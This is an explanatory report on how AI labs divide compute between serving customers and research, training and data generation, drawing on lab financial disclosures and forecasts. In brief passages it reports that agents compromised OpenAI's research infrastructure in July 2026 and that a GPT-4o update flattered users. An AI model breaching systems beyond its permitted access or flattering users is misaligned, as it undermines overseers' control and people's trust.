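A chip does the same work for a rollout as for a customer's request. The common open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, handle both, so moving a machine from one job to the other mostly means loading different weights. Rollouts are also easy to interrupt, because nobody is waiting for them and the lab can stop a half-finished attempt and continue it later.

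Customer demand varies over the day, so a lab with enough chips to serve everyone at the peak has some to spare at other times. DeepSeek said in early 2025 that it served V3 and R1 on all of its inference machines during the day and moved some of them to research and training at night. Over one 24-hour period, serving used 278 machines at its peak and about 227 on average, with eight chips in each. If all 278 were available around the clock, about 51 were free on average, or 18 percent, which is roughly 9,800 chip-hours a day. At that rate, 15 days of spare time could have supplied the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero, R1 and their training examples. DeepSeek didn't say how much of the night work was rollouts.

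Spare capacity like this lets a lab generate data without taking chips from customers, but the amount is limited because overnight agents and customers in other time zones add demand during the quiet hours. The practice also makes it harder to measure how compute is divided, because someone who sorts chips by what the lab bought them for would count the overnight rollouts as serving.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly research chips can be reassigned. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reworked their software. On August 7, OpenAI required its Astra models, but no others, to run in more secure environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement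 learning on Astra models fell by 59 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop.

These percentages imply that Astra had about a quarter of the chips beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The chips moved within a week because researchers already had other training they could run on them. But this all happened within research, so we can't infer from it how readily OpenAI would give the same chips to customers.

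### Where the next chip is worth most

Economists have a standard rule for dividing a limited resource, which is to use each unit where it adds the most value. If one more chip-hour is worth $5 in serving and $8 in data generation, a lab gains $3 by moving an hour from serving to data generation. Each further hour gains less, because the lab has to turn away better-paying customers and generate less useful data. It should stop when the next hour is worth the same in both uses. If the lab has C chip-hours and uses x of them for serving, the best split satisfies

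V_S′(x) = V_D′(C − x)

where V_S′ and V_D′ are the values of one more chip-hour of serving and of data generation.

The best use of a chip-hour depends on what it would add to serving or data generation, not on the total value of either. Serving may bring in billions of dollars even when one more chip-hour would only let free users send a few more messages. At night, when chips would otherwise be idle, extra serving capacity is worth nothing, so almost any useful rollout is worth running, but at the daily peak the same rollout might displace a paying customer.

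A chip-hour of serving is worth what customers pay for it, plus the chance that they stay or that free users start paying. The value of using that chip-hour to generate data is the extra revenue a better model brings in later. Suppose a lab uses 1 billion chip-hours over six months to serve customers, who pay it $5 billion, or $5 per chip-hour. If a set of training data would let the lab charge 1 percent more for the same compute for six months, until its competitors catch up, the data is worth $50 million, which is what customers pay for 10 million chip-hours of serving.

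The price cancels out of this calculation, so a 1 percent improvement is worth 1 percent of the chip-hours the lab uses for serving while its lead lasts. If longer thinking doubles serving to 2 billion chip-hours, the same improvement becomes worth 20 million. Longer thinking for users therefore makes training data more valuable to the lab, even if the data stays the same.

How much more data the lab should generate depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the percentage gain is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in data generation adds the same amount. The next hour's gain is then k/h, where h is the number of hours already used and k is a constant. With H hours of serving, the next hour of data generation is worth (k/h) × H hours of serving. The lab should continue until this equals one, which gives

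h = kH

Data generation should therefore double when serving doubles. The same reasoning applies to pre-training and experiments, which also improve the model. If all of them double, serving's share of compute stays the same. But if scores level off or the lab runs out of good problems, data generation should grow more slowly than serving.

The value of the data also depends on how long the lab's lead lasts. The assumed six months may be too long, since a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks. A three-month lead would halve the value of the data, as would a 50 percent chance that the training fails. Labs can't know these numbers precisely, so managers can easily disagree about how to split the chips.

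Pricing also affects how many more chips go to serving when models think longer. Developers who use a model through its API pay for thinking tokens, so longer thinking brings in more revenue. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so if their answers take twice as many tokens, the lab earns $2.50 per chip-hour instead of $5, unless better answers attract or keep enough subscribers to make up for it. The lab may then do better to shorten thinking or lower usage limits than to find more chips.

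### How each side changes the other

Distillation requires generating more data but reduces the compute needed for serving. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores of R1 and the models that DeepSeek distilled from it. The table's third column uses the 2N rule to estimate each model's compute per token from its size.

| Model | Active parameters | Compute per token, relative to R1 | MATH | GPQA |
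|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 100% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 38% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 19% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 4% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model uses about a fifth of R1's compute per token. It scores within five points of R1 on competition mathematics but 22 points lower on the science questions. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. A lab can therefore save much more compute on routine requests than on difficult ones.

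With these savings, data generation doesn't have to grow as much to keep serving's share of compute steady. In the worked budget with Dean's shares, it had to grow 4.35-fold when serving doubled. If distillation holds serving's growth to 50 percent, data generation has to grow only about 2.7-fold. Some of the saving is lost if cheaper answers lead customers to ask for more.

Better models also bring more demand, but only after the lab has used chips to generate data, then trained and released the new model. A lab that moves chips to research this year may have to move them back to serving next year, so its split can change a lot even if the long-run average stays the same. Revenue from the extra demand also pays for more chips, which enlarges the budget for both serving and research.

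Some of the extra demand is for longer answers, because reinforcement learning also teaches models to make better use of long chains of thought. Training on the same rollouts can therefore raise both the number of requests and the tokens per request. This increases the compute needed for serving, unless the lab also trains the model to think more briefly.

Customers can supply a wide range of realistic tasks, which labs find harder to buy than chips. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on business customers' data. Where the terms allow it, a lab can turn common requests into problems for reinforcement learning and use the customer's reaction as a rough signal of success.

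A lab needs less compute for data generation if customers' conversations replace data it would otherwise generate. But it can use more if those conversations contain problems it couldn't have written itself, because those problems are worth making rollouts on. The second effect is probably larger, since good problems and verifiers are scarcer than computing power, so growth in serving probably also helps data generation grow.

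But customers are poor judges of a model's answers on many tasks. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users, and later said a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. The most valuable tasks may also come from businesses, whose data the terms of service usually protect from use in training.

Competitors can learn from the answers too. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while DeepSeek's distillation used only about 4 billion. Selling access to a model therefore shortens the lead a lab gained from training it, which makes further research less valuable. A lab can protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to selected customers, but it gives up revenue by doing so.

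A lab that gives too little compute to research eventually has a model that few people will pay for, and one that gives too little to customers loses the revenue that buys its chips. These risks discourage labs from giving nearly all their compute to either use. But the consequences take months to appear, while demand can change within a day, so they do little to keep the split steady from one quarter to the next.

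### Why GPT-5 probably had a smaller final run than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less compute in its final training run than its immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to high returns to post-training and a shortage of time.

Until reasoning training arrived around September 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Epoch AI supposes, for example, that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Tripling the pre-training would then have cost another $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling the post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training, so each extra dollar spent on post-training bought about 100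 times as much improvement.

Epoch AI also estimates that the new methods could cut pre-training by roughly a factor of ten with no loss of performance. On the same illustrative figures, OpenAI could match a $202 million training run with a $22 million one. The estimated saving varies between benchmarks and is based on limited data.

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as its data, time and experimental compute allowed, and then released it as GPT-5. Based on returns alone, OpenAI should have kept adding post-training until another dollar spent there was worth no more than a dollar spent elsewhere. It could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But bigger models take more time and compute to run in training environments, which slows every experiment, and OpenAI would have needed more high-quality problems than it had. OpenAI also faced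 pressure to release a model soon, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

This is an outsider's reconstruction, but it fits the rule about the next unit of compute once the rule accounts for time. A better model that arrives six months late may be worth less than a slightly worse one now, because customers can leave in the meantime. Market pressure therefore pushes labs both to move chips from research to customers and to favour research that can improve a product soon.

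Serving costs may also have influenced the decision. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the pre-training compute needs about a third as much compute per token. The saving disappears if the model writes three times as many tokens. Epoch AI is unsure how much serving costs mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it.

OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute nearly doubled in the same year, even though the final run was smaller, and Epoch AI points to experiments' growing need for compute. Reasoning models therefore seem to have increased experiments as well as data generation. The worked budget left out the increase in experiments because it held everything else constant. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* had found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to inference and final training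 runs. Dean's figure for experiments is much lower, at 4 percent, mainly because the forecast lists synthetic data and training separately.

Epoch AI expected this pattern to be temporary, because once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, it can no longer improve a model for relatively little compute. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-5.

### Agents that work for the lab

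Labs' own researchers now compete with customers for inference. In Dean's breakdown, staff use accounted for 1 percent of a leading lab's compute in 2024. By mid-August 2026, according to OpenAI, its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Together, the researchers' agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than the humans did.

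Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (October 2026) fitted growth rates to OpenAI's data, allowing the rate to change over time. The title refers to the most recent rate. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on November 18, put median use at $2,400 a day. That is four times the August figure within about three months, which implies a doubling time of at most six weeks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, or $1,400 per working day.

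Better models seem to be one cause. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that a jump in late July came when researchers got access to GPT-6 Astra. If so, better models increase demand inside the lab too, without the delay of a public release.

OpenAI's staff also have unlimited usage, while customers have to pay or stay within a quota. A researcher who pays nothing for an agent has reason to run it even when its work is worth less than a customer would have paid for the same chips. Some of the growth may therefore be low-value work. But the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown, so agents may not explain the whole increase.

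A rough calculation shows how large this use could become. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers who use an average of $4,000 a day, with heavy users pulling the average above the median. Over 250 working days, that comes to $2 billion at list prices. If the list price is twice the cost of the computing, the lab spends $1 billion, compared with the roughly $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2025. If usage doubled three more times, the lab would spend $8 billion. The true cost is closer to the list price when chips are so scarce that this use displaces paying customers.

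Agents also increase the demand for other research compute. A researcher with several agents can write and start more experiments, and each experiment needs its own chips. OpenAI expects that compute may limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease, which would make each additional research chip more valuable. The models this research produces make the agents more useful, which strengthens the case for giving chips to research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from running the best models on a lab's own research were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but would probably grow over the next few years.

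Monitoring also takes more compute as inference grows. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers, according to Mink of the newsletter The Rundown AI. Dean estimated about 5 percent for monitoring customers' traffic.

Dividing compute into serving on one side and research and training on the other still works for accounting, because staff use counts as research. But the division no longer isolates the effects of longer thinking and data generation. In the worked budget, when serving doubled, data generation had to grow from 20 chips to 87 to hold serving at 33 percent. If staff use also grows from 1 chip to 15, data generation only has to reach 73. If data generation only doubles to 40, staff use has to grow to 48 chips, which would take between five and six doublings.

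Monthly doubling can't continue for long, since it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year. But a few more months of it could keep serving's share steady even in a lab where data generation had fallen well short of offsetting longer thinking. The categories also overlap. OpenAI classifies building datasets as a research task, so some of the tokens its researchers' agents use may already be going into training data.

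## What labs' spending shows so far

OpenAI spent roughly a quarter of its compute budget on serving users in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share of compute spending that went to serving users fell from about 44 percent in the first half of 2025 to about 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

These figures come from leaked documents, press reports and share prospectuses, and none of them lists data generation separately. They also measure dollars, which are only a rough guide to chips. For each lab and period, the calculation is

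serving share = inference compute / (inference compute + R&D compute)

where R&D compute means research and training compute.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI gave investors documents about its finances, which journalists also saw. Based on the press reports, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research figure, spreading the cost over several years and counting only one year's portion. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for all R&D compute.

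On these figures, serving took $1.8 billion of $6.8 billion, or 26 percent. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead, the share would be 23 percent. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI still finds the totals plausible, partly because OpenAI had about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and would have kept about half after paying for inference.

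About $500 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs. The largest of these was probably GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated by assuming 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million, so this one model may account for most of the $500 million. The other $4.5 billion or so went to experiments, data generation and other research, and was two and a half times what OpenAI spent on serving.

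OpenAI's spending on cloud compute rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI describes the 2025 spending as split roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, which would be about $8 billion each. Subtracting the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute instead leaves $7.3 billion, or 45 percent, for serving.

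Either way, spending on serving grew at least fourfold in a year, while spending on R&D compute less than doubled. To keep serving's share at 26 percent, R&D compute spending would have had to reach at least $20 billion, more than OpenAI's whole compute budget. Any growth in data generation was far too small to offset the growth in serving.

Longer thinking was only one cause of that growth. OpenAI was also serving around a billion people, and it had released new products. To isolate the effect of longer thinking, we would need the number of requests and the average tokens per request in both years, which OpenAI hasn't published.

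OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked in June 2026, show that the company spent $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. This fits a compute bill of around $16 billion, but it doesn't reveal much about the split between research and serving, since OpenAI rented chips from Microsoft for both.

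### Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025

Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on reports in The Information, a technology news site, that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40 percent. Gross margin is the fraction of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, so with revenue of $4.5 billion, those costs were $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counts all of them as inference compute, which makes serving about 40 percent of the $6.8 billion spent on training and serving combined. The share may have been slightly lower if the $2.7 billion included other costs, such as customer support.

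The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai published their costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $38 million on inference and $142 million on R&D compute in the first nine months of 2025, so inference made up 21 percent of the total. Z.ai spent $9 million on inference and $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, so inference made up about 5 percent. MiniMax's share is uncertain because Denain and Wu give almost the same R&D figure, $141 million, for twelve months. If they are right about the period, MiniMax spent less on R&D compute over the nine months, and inference made up a larger share.

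A lab can have a low serving share even if its models think at length. Z.ai had only $27 million of revenue in that half-year, so it had few paying customers to serve. It also publishes its models' weights, so other companies can run the models, and the compute they use doesn't appear in Z.ai's accounts.

Final training runs took a minority of R&D compute at both MiniMax and Z.ai, as they did at OpenAI. But MiniMax's share of 22.6 percent depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's and OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the 12 percent a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs but couldn't remove the research behind them.

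### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion over the same period.

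The figure for the part of this that went to customers has to come from another line of the accounts, cost of revenue. It was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, up 135 percent from about $1.02 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If all cost of revenue was compute, the split was as follows.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
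|---|---|---|---|
| Serving (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.35-fold |
| All other compute and infrastructure | $1.31 billion | $6.5 billion | 5-fold |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Serving share | 44% | 27% | |

Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for "computing and infrastructure costs for research and development". That can't be compute alone, because it exceeds the total compute and infrastructure expense. It is probably Anthropic's entire R&D expense, including researchers' pay. In that case, Anthropic spent at most the $6.5 billion in the table on research and training compute.

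The opposite happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending on serving more than doubled, but the rest of its compute budget grew about twice as fast. Serving would have kept its 44 percent share if the rest had grown 2.35-fold, to about $3.1 billion. Anthropic spent around $3.5 billion more than that. Any part of that excess may have gone to data generation, but it may also have gone to pre-training, experiments or researchers' own agents.

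### What the 85 percent margin counts

The headline of an article by Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, refers to Anthropic's gross margin. It follows from the figures above:

(16.286 − 2.4) / 16.286 = 85%

The margin compares what customers paid with what it cost to serve them. It excludes compute for training, experiments and data generation, so Anthropic could have an 85 percent margin and still report an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year.

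The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives a margin of only about 12 percent. Anthropic earned $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving in that period. A year later it earned $6.80, because revenue had grown 14-fold while the cost of serving had little more than doubled.

Customers were using the models much more. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Much of the increase probably came from agents and longer chains of thought, which should raise the share of compute used for serving.

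Serving's share fell anyway, so tokens must have become much cheaper to produce, or Anthropic must have charged more for them. Cheaper production probably explains a good part of the change. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But new models can also be more expensive than the ones customers used before, so we can't tell from revenue alone whether customers used more tokens or switched to more expensive models.

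### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2 to add its results for July to September. Revenue was $16.956 billion, and compute and infrastructure expense was $9.863 billion, more than in the first two quarters combined. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, calculates that revenue was 1.72 times this expense, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. Second-quarter compute must therefore have cost about $5.6 billion, so the expense rose 78 percent in three months, while revenue rose 47 percent.

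Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of the total on compute rented at short notice, which it describes in the prospectus as costing "significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. If it cost 50 percent more, the same chips would have cost $3.3 billion under a multi-year contract, and the total would have been $8.2 billion. With that premium, and assuming Anthropic rented little at short notice in the second quarter, the number of chips it used grew by about 47 percent, no faster than its revenue.

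The totals don't show whether serving's share kept falling. Serving would have cost about $2.5 billion, or 26 percent of the compute bill, at the first half's 85 percent margin, but $5.1 billion, or 52 percent, at a 70 percent margin. The lower margin is plausible because Anthropic was short of capacity for customers earlier in the year and may have rented the extra chips for them. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute spending doesn't establish a gross margin, because the spending includes compute that Anthropic used for purposes other than serving customers.

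### Serving's share by lab and period

| Lab and period | Serving | R&D and other compute | Serving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.3–8.2 billion | $8.2–9 billion | 45–50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.02 billion | $1.31 billion | 44% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 27% |
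| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $38 million | $142 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $9 million | $183 million | 5% |

The share clearly rose at OpenAI and, according to these accounts, clearly fell at Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai have data for only one period each, so their figures don't show a trend.

Subtracting the first half of 2025 from Anthropic's full-year figures leaves $4.5 billion for the second half, of which about $1.7 billion, or 38 percent, went to serving. Serving's share would then have fallen from 44 to 38 to 27 percent over three half-years. But the full-year figures come from December 2025 press reports and the others from the prospectus, and the two sources may define their categories differently.

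Total spending has grown quickly at both labs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget.

Serving costs keep their share of a lab's compute budget only if they grow as fast as the budget. Anthropic's grew more slowly, since its cost of revenue grew only 2.35-fold in the year to the first half of 2026. OpenAI's serving costs grew faster than its budget in 2025, but there is no comparable figure yet for 2026.

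Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It is also offering about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17. The sale would raise $56 to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for around six quarters of compute at the third quarter's rate. A lab with this much money can expand research without taking chips from customers, so the share of its compute that serves users may fall simply because research has grown.

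### Free users and cloud partners

A lab's serving costs may not include its free users. Companies with a free product often book the cost of free users as sales and marketing, because they hope some of them will start paying. If Anthropic does this, part of the $6.5 billion in "other" compute went to serving them.

Anthropic would have had to spend another $1.5 billion on free users to bring serving's share back up to 44 percent in the first half of 2026. That would be more than 60 percent of what it spent on paying customers, which seems too much for a company that gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses paying by usage. Free users may make the fall in serving's share look somewhat larger than it was, but they probably can't explain all of it.

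How free users are counted could matter far more at OpenAI, because most ChatGPT users don't pay. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from different documents, and if only one set included free users in inference, part of the rise from 26 percent would come from the difference in accounting. Epoch AI says it groups training and research compute because it doesn't know exactly how OpenAI separates them.

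Cloud companies also sell access to the labs' models. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run Claude for their customers, and it records all the revenue as its own. It pays the cloud companies a share of that revenue, which came to $360 million in 2025. From that payment, Epoch AI estimates that sales through cloud companies brought in roughly $1 billion and used about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute.

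OpenAI had a different arrangement with Microsoft. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent of the revenue when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, and Microsoft paid for the chips. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received none of this revenue. Epoch AI's high estimate is that Microsoft used up to a quarter as much compute to serve customers who bought the models from it as OpenAI had in total.

A fair comparison of the two labs has to treat these customers the same way. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in 2025 and used 50 for serving, while Microsoft used another 25 to serve OpenAI's models. If we count the cloud companies' customers for both labs, serving would take 75 of 125 units, or 60 percent, for OpenAI, compared with 40 percent for Anthropic. If we leave those customers out, OpenAI's share is 50 percent and Anthropic's is 33 percent. Either way, the gap is wider than the 10 points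 between the reported figures of 50 and 40 percent.

Customers can also switch from buying OpenAI's models through Microsoft to buying them directly, which raises OpenAI's serving share even though nobody is using more tokens.

### From dollars to chips

A dollar buys different amounts of computing in different years and from different suppliers. OpenAI's compute spending rose 2.4-fold in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 4.5-fold, from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips to 1.74 million. Some of this gap arises because spending covers the whole year, while the chip counts are for the end of December. Newer chips also deliver more computing per dollar.

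Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but Epoch AI's central estimates suggest it finished the year with 68 percent as much computing power. Anthropic's share was equivalent to 1.19 million H100s. This may be because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year. It also relies heavily on chips that Amazon and Google design, which may cost less than Nvidia's. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a difference in accounting either.

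Such price differences make serving's share of computing differ from its share of spending if a lab uses different chips for serving and research. Suppose a lab spends $50 million each on serving and research, and an hour of H100-equivalent computing costs $1 on its serving chips but $2 on its research chips. Serving then gets half of the money but two thirds of the computing.

Denain and Wu point out that research chips spend more time idle than chips in a final training run, because experiments fail, need debugging or wait for other work to finish. Final runs can therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending. If they take 10 percent of R&D spending, and their chips run at 30 percent utilisation while all others run at 10 percent, they account for a quarter of the computation.

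The short-term rentals of 2026 also make spending a less accurate guide to how labs divide their chips. If a lab rents expensive chips to meet a surge in customer demand, serving will make up a larger share of its spending than of its chips. Renting them for research has the opposite effect. Anthropic's 27 percent is from before the third quarter's $5.0 billion of rentals, so it is probably a better guide to chips than a share from that quarter would be.

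None of this is likely to reverse the direction of change at either lab, but the size of the change is much less certain. OpenAI's serving share, measured in dollars, rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. For the share measured in chips to have stayed at 26 percent, a dollar would have had to buy almost three times as much computing for research as for serving in 2025, after buying the same amount for both in 2024.

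### How much compute the final runs took

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP each (Kaplan, 2026). These include some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. The figure helps show where the research compute goes. It includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

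A run of 10^26 FLOP is small for a lab with Anthropic's resources. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 25 percent utilisation, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have finished such a run in about four days. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but even at 5 percent utilisation the run would have taken about 20 days.

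A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation, which would cost about $225 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic spent up to $6.5 billion on research and training compute in the first half of 2026, and ten such runs would cost about a third of that. Final training runs used a minority of R&D compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The same was probably true of Anthropic, unless its largest models used far more than 10^26 FLOP.

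Erdil argues that a lab should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference, and these figures are within the range that argument allows. Anthropic's $2.4 billion serving bill for half a year would have paid for about ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Several models shared that bill, so the ratio for a typical model was lower, but serving probably still took more compute than the final training runs. If "training" means all research and training compute, it took up to 2.7 times as much as serving.

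If the final runs were this small, their rollouts can't have used much of Anthropic's compute. Any data generation that used about as much compute as serving users must have happened in other work, such as producing synthetic text, running reinforcement-learning experiments or training unreleased models.

In the example of a million problems, a 100-billion-parameter model generated tokens for about $2.20 per million. If data generation took 20 percent of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026, the share that Dean assumed for synthetic data in 2024, it cost $1.8 billion. At the example's price, that would buy about 800 trillion tokens, more than 50 times as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. A larger model would produce fewer tokens for the same money, and long agent tasks each use many tokens. That would still be an enormous amount of data, and it's fair to doubt that Anthropic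 generated that much.

### Why a steady share would not prove an offset

In the worked budget, a steady serving share was weak evidence of an offset, because pre-training and experiments could have grown instead of data generation. The labs' accounts don't list data generation separately, so we can't use them to tell which happened.

A steady share for the whole industry would be even weaker evidence, because opposite changes at different labs can cancel out. OpenAI's serving share rose from 26 to about 50 percent in one year, and Anthropic's fell from 44 to 27 percent in a different year. The simple average of the two rises only from 35 percent to 38 or 39. This isn't a real industry figure, since the years don't match, but someone who saw only the averages might conclude that little had changed.

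Serving's falling share of Anthropic's compute spending doesn't prove that data generation has more than offset longer thinking, either. Anthropic's serving costs fell sharply relative to its revenue, and its total compute spending rose nearly fourfold in a year. Both changes would have lowered serving's share even if data generation hadn't grown.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. They aim to slow down research on AI capabilities, but the disclosures would also replace estimates based on spending with direct measurements. Their example separates serving customers from safety filters, idle chips and two kinds of research, and it marks the part of customer traffic that a lab later trains on. But it groups all capabilities research together,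 so to test for an offset, the auditor would also have to report how much of that compute went to generating training data.

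## Forecasts of the split and what they assume

Labs don't publish how much compute they use to generate training data, so forecasters have to guess. The most detailed public guess is in Dean's compute supplement to AI 2027, from April 2025. It forecasts how a leading AI company will divide its chips through the end of 2027, and bases the 2024 figures on OpenAI. Dean describes the projections of total compute as informed forecasts, but calls the section on how the company uses its compute "a best guess".

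| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Pre-training | 24% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
| Post-training | 16% | 20% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running models for the lab's own research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
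| Average compute, in H100 equivalents | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |

The last column describes the version of the scenario in which the company keeps racing instead of slowing down.

### Where the 20 percent for synthetic data comes from

Dean guessed that OpenAI used an average of 50,000 of its 250,000 chips for synthetic data in 2024, then gave an example of what those chips could have produced. In the example, a large unreleased model with 2 trillion parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, all used for training. GPT-4o, which has an estimated 200 billion active parameters, writes another 500 trillion. After searching and grading, OpenAI keeps about one in 16 of GPT-4o's tokens, or 30 trillion, for a total of 35 trillion training tokens.

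By the 2N rule, the large model needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o needs 2 × 10^26, so GPT-4o accounts for about 90 percent of the total compute. Because OpenAI discards most of GPT-4o's output, each token it keeps from GPT-4o takes about 60 percent more compute than one from a model ten times the size.

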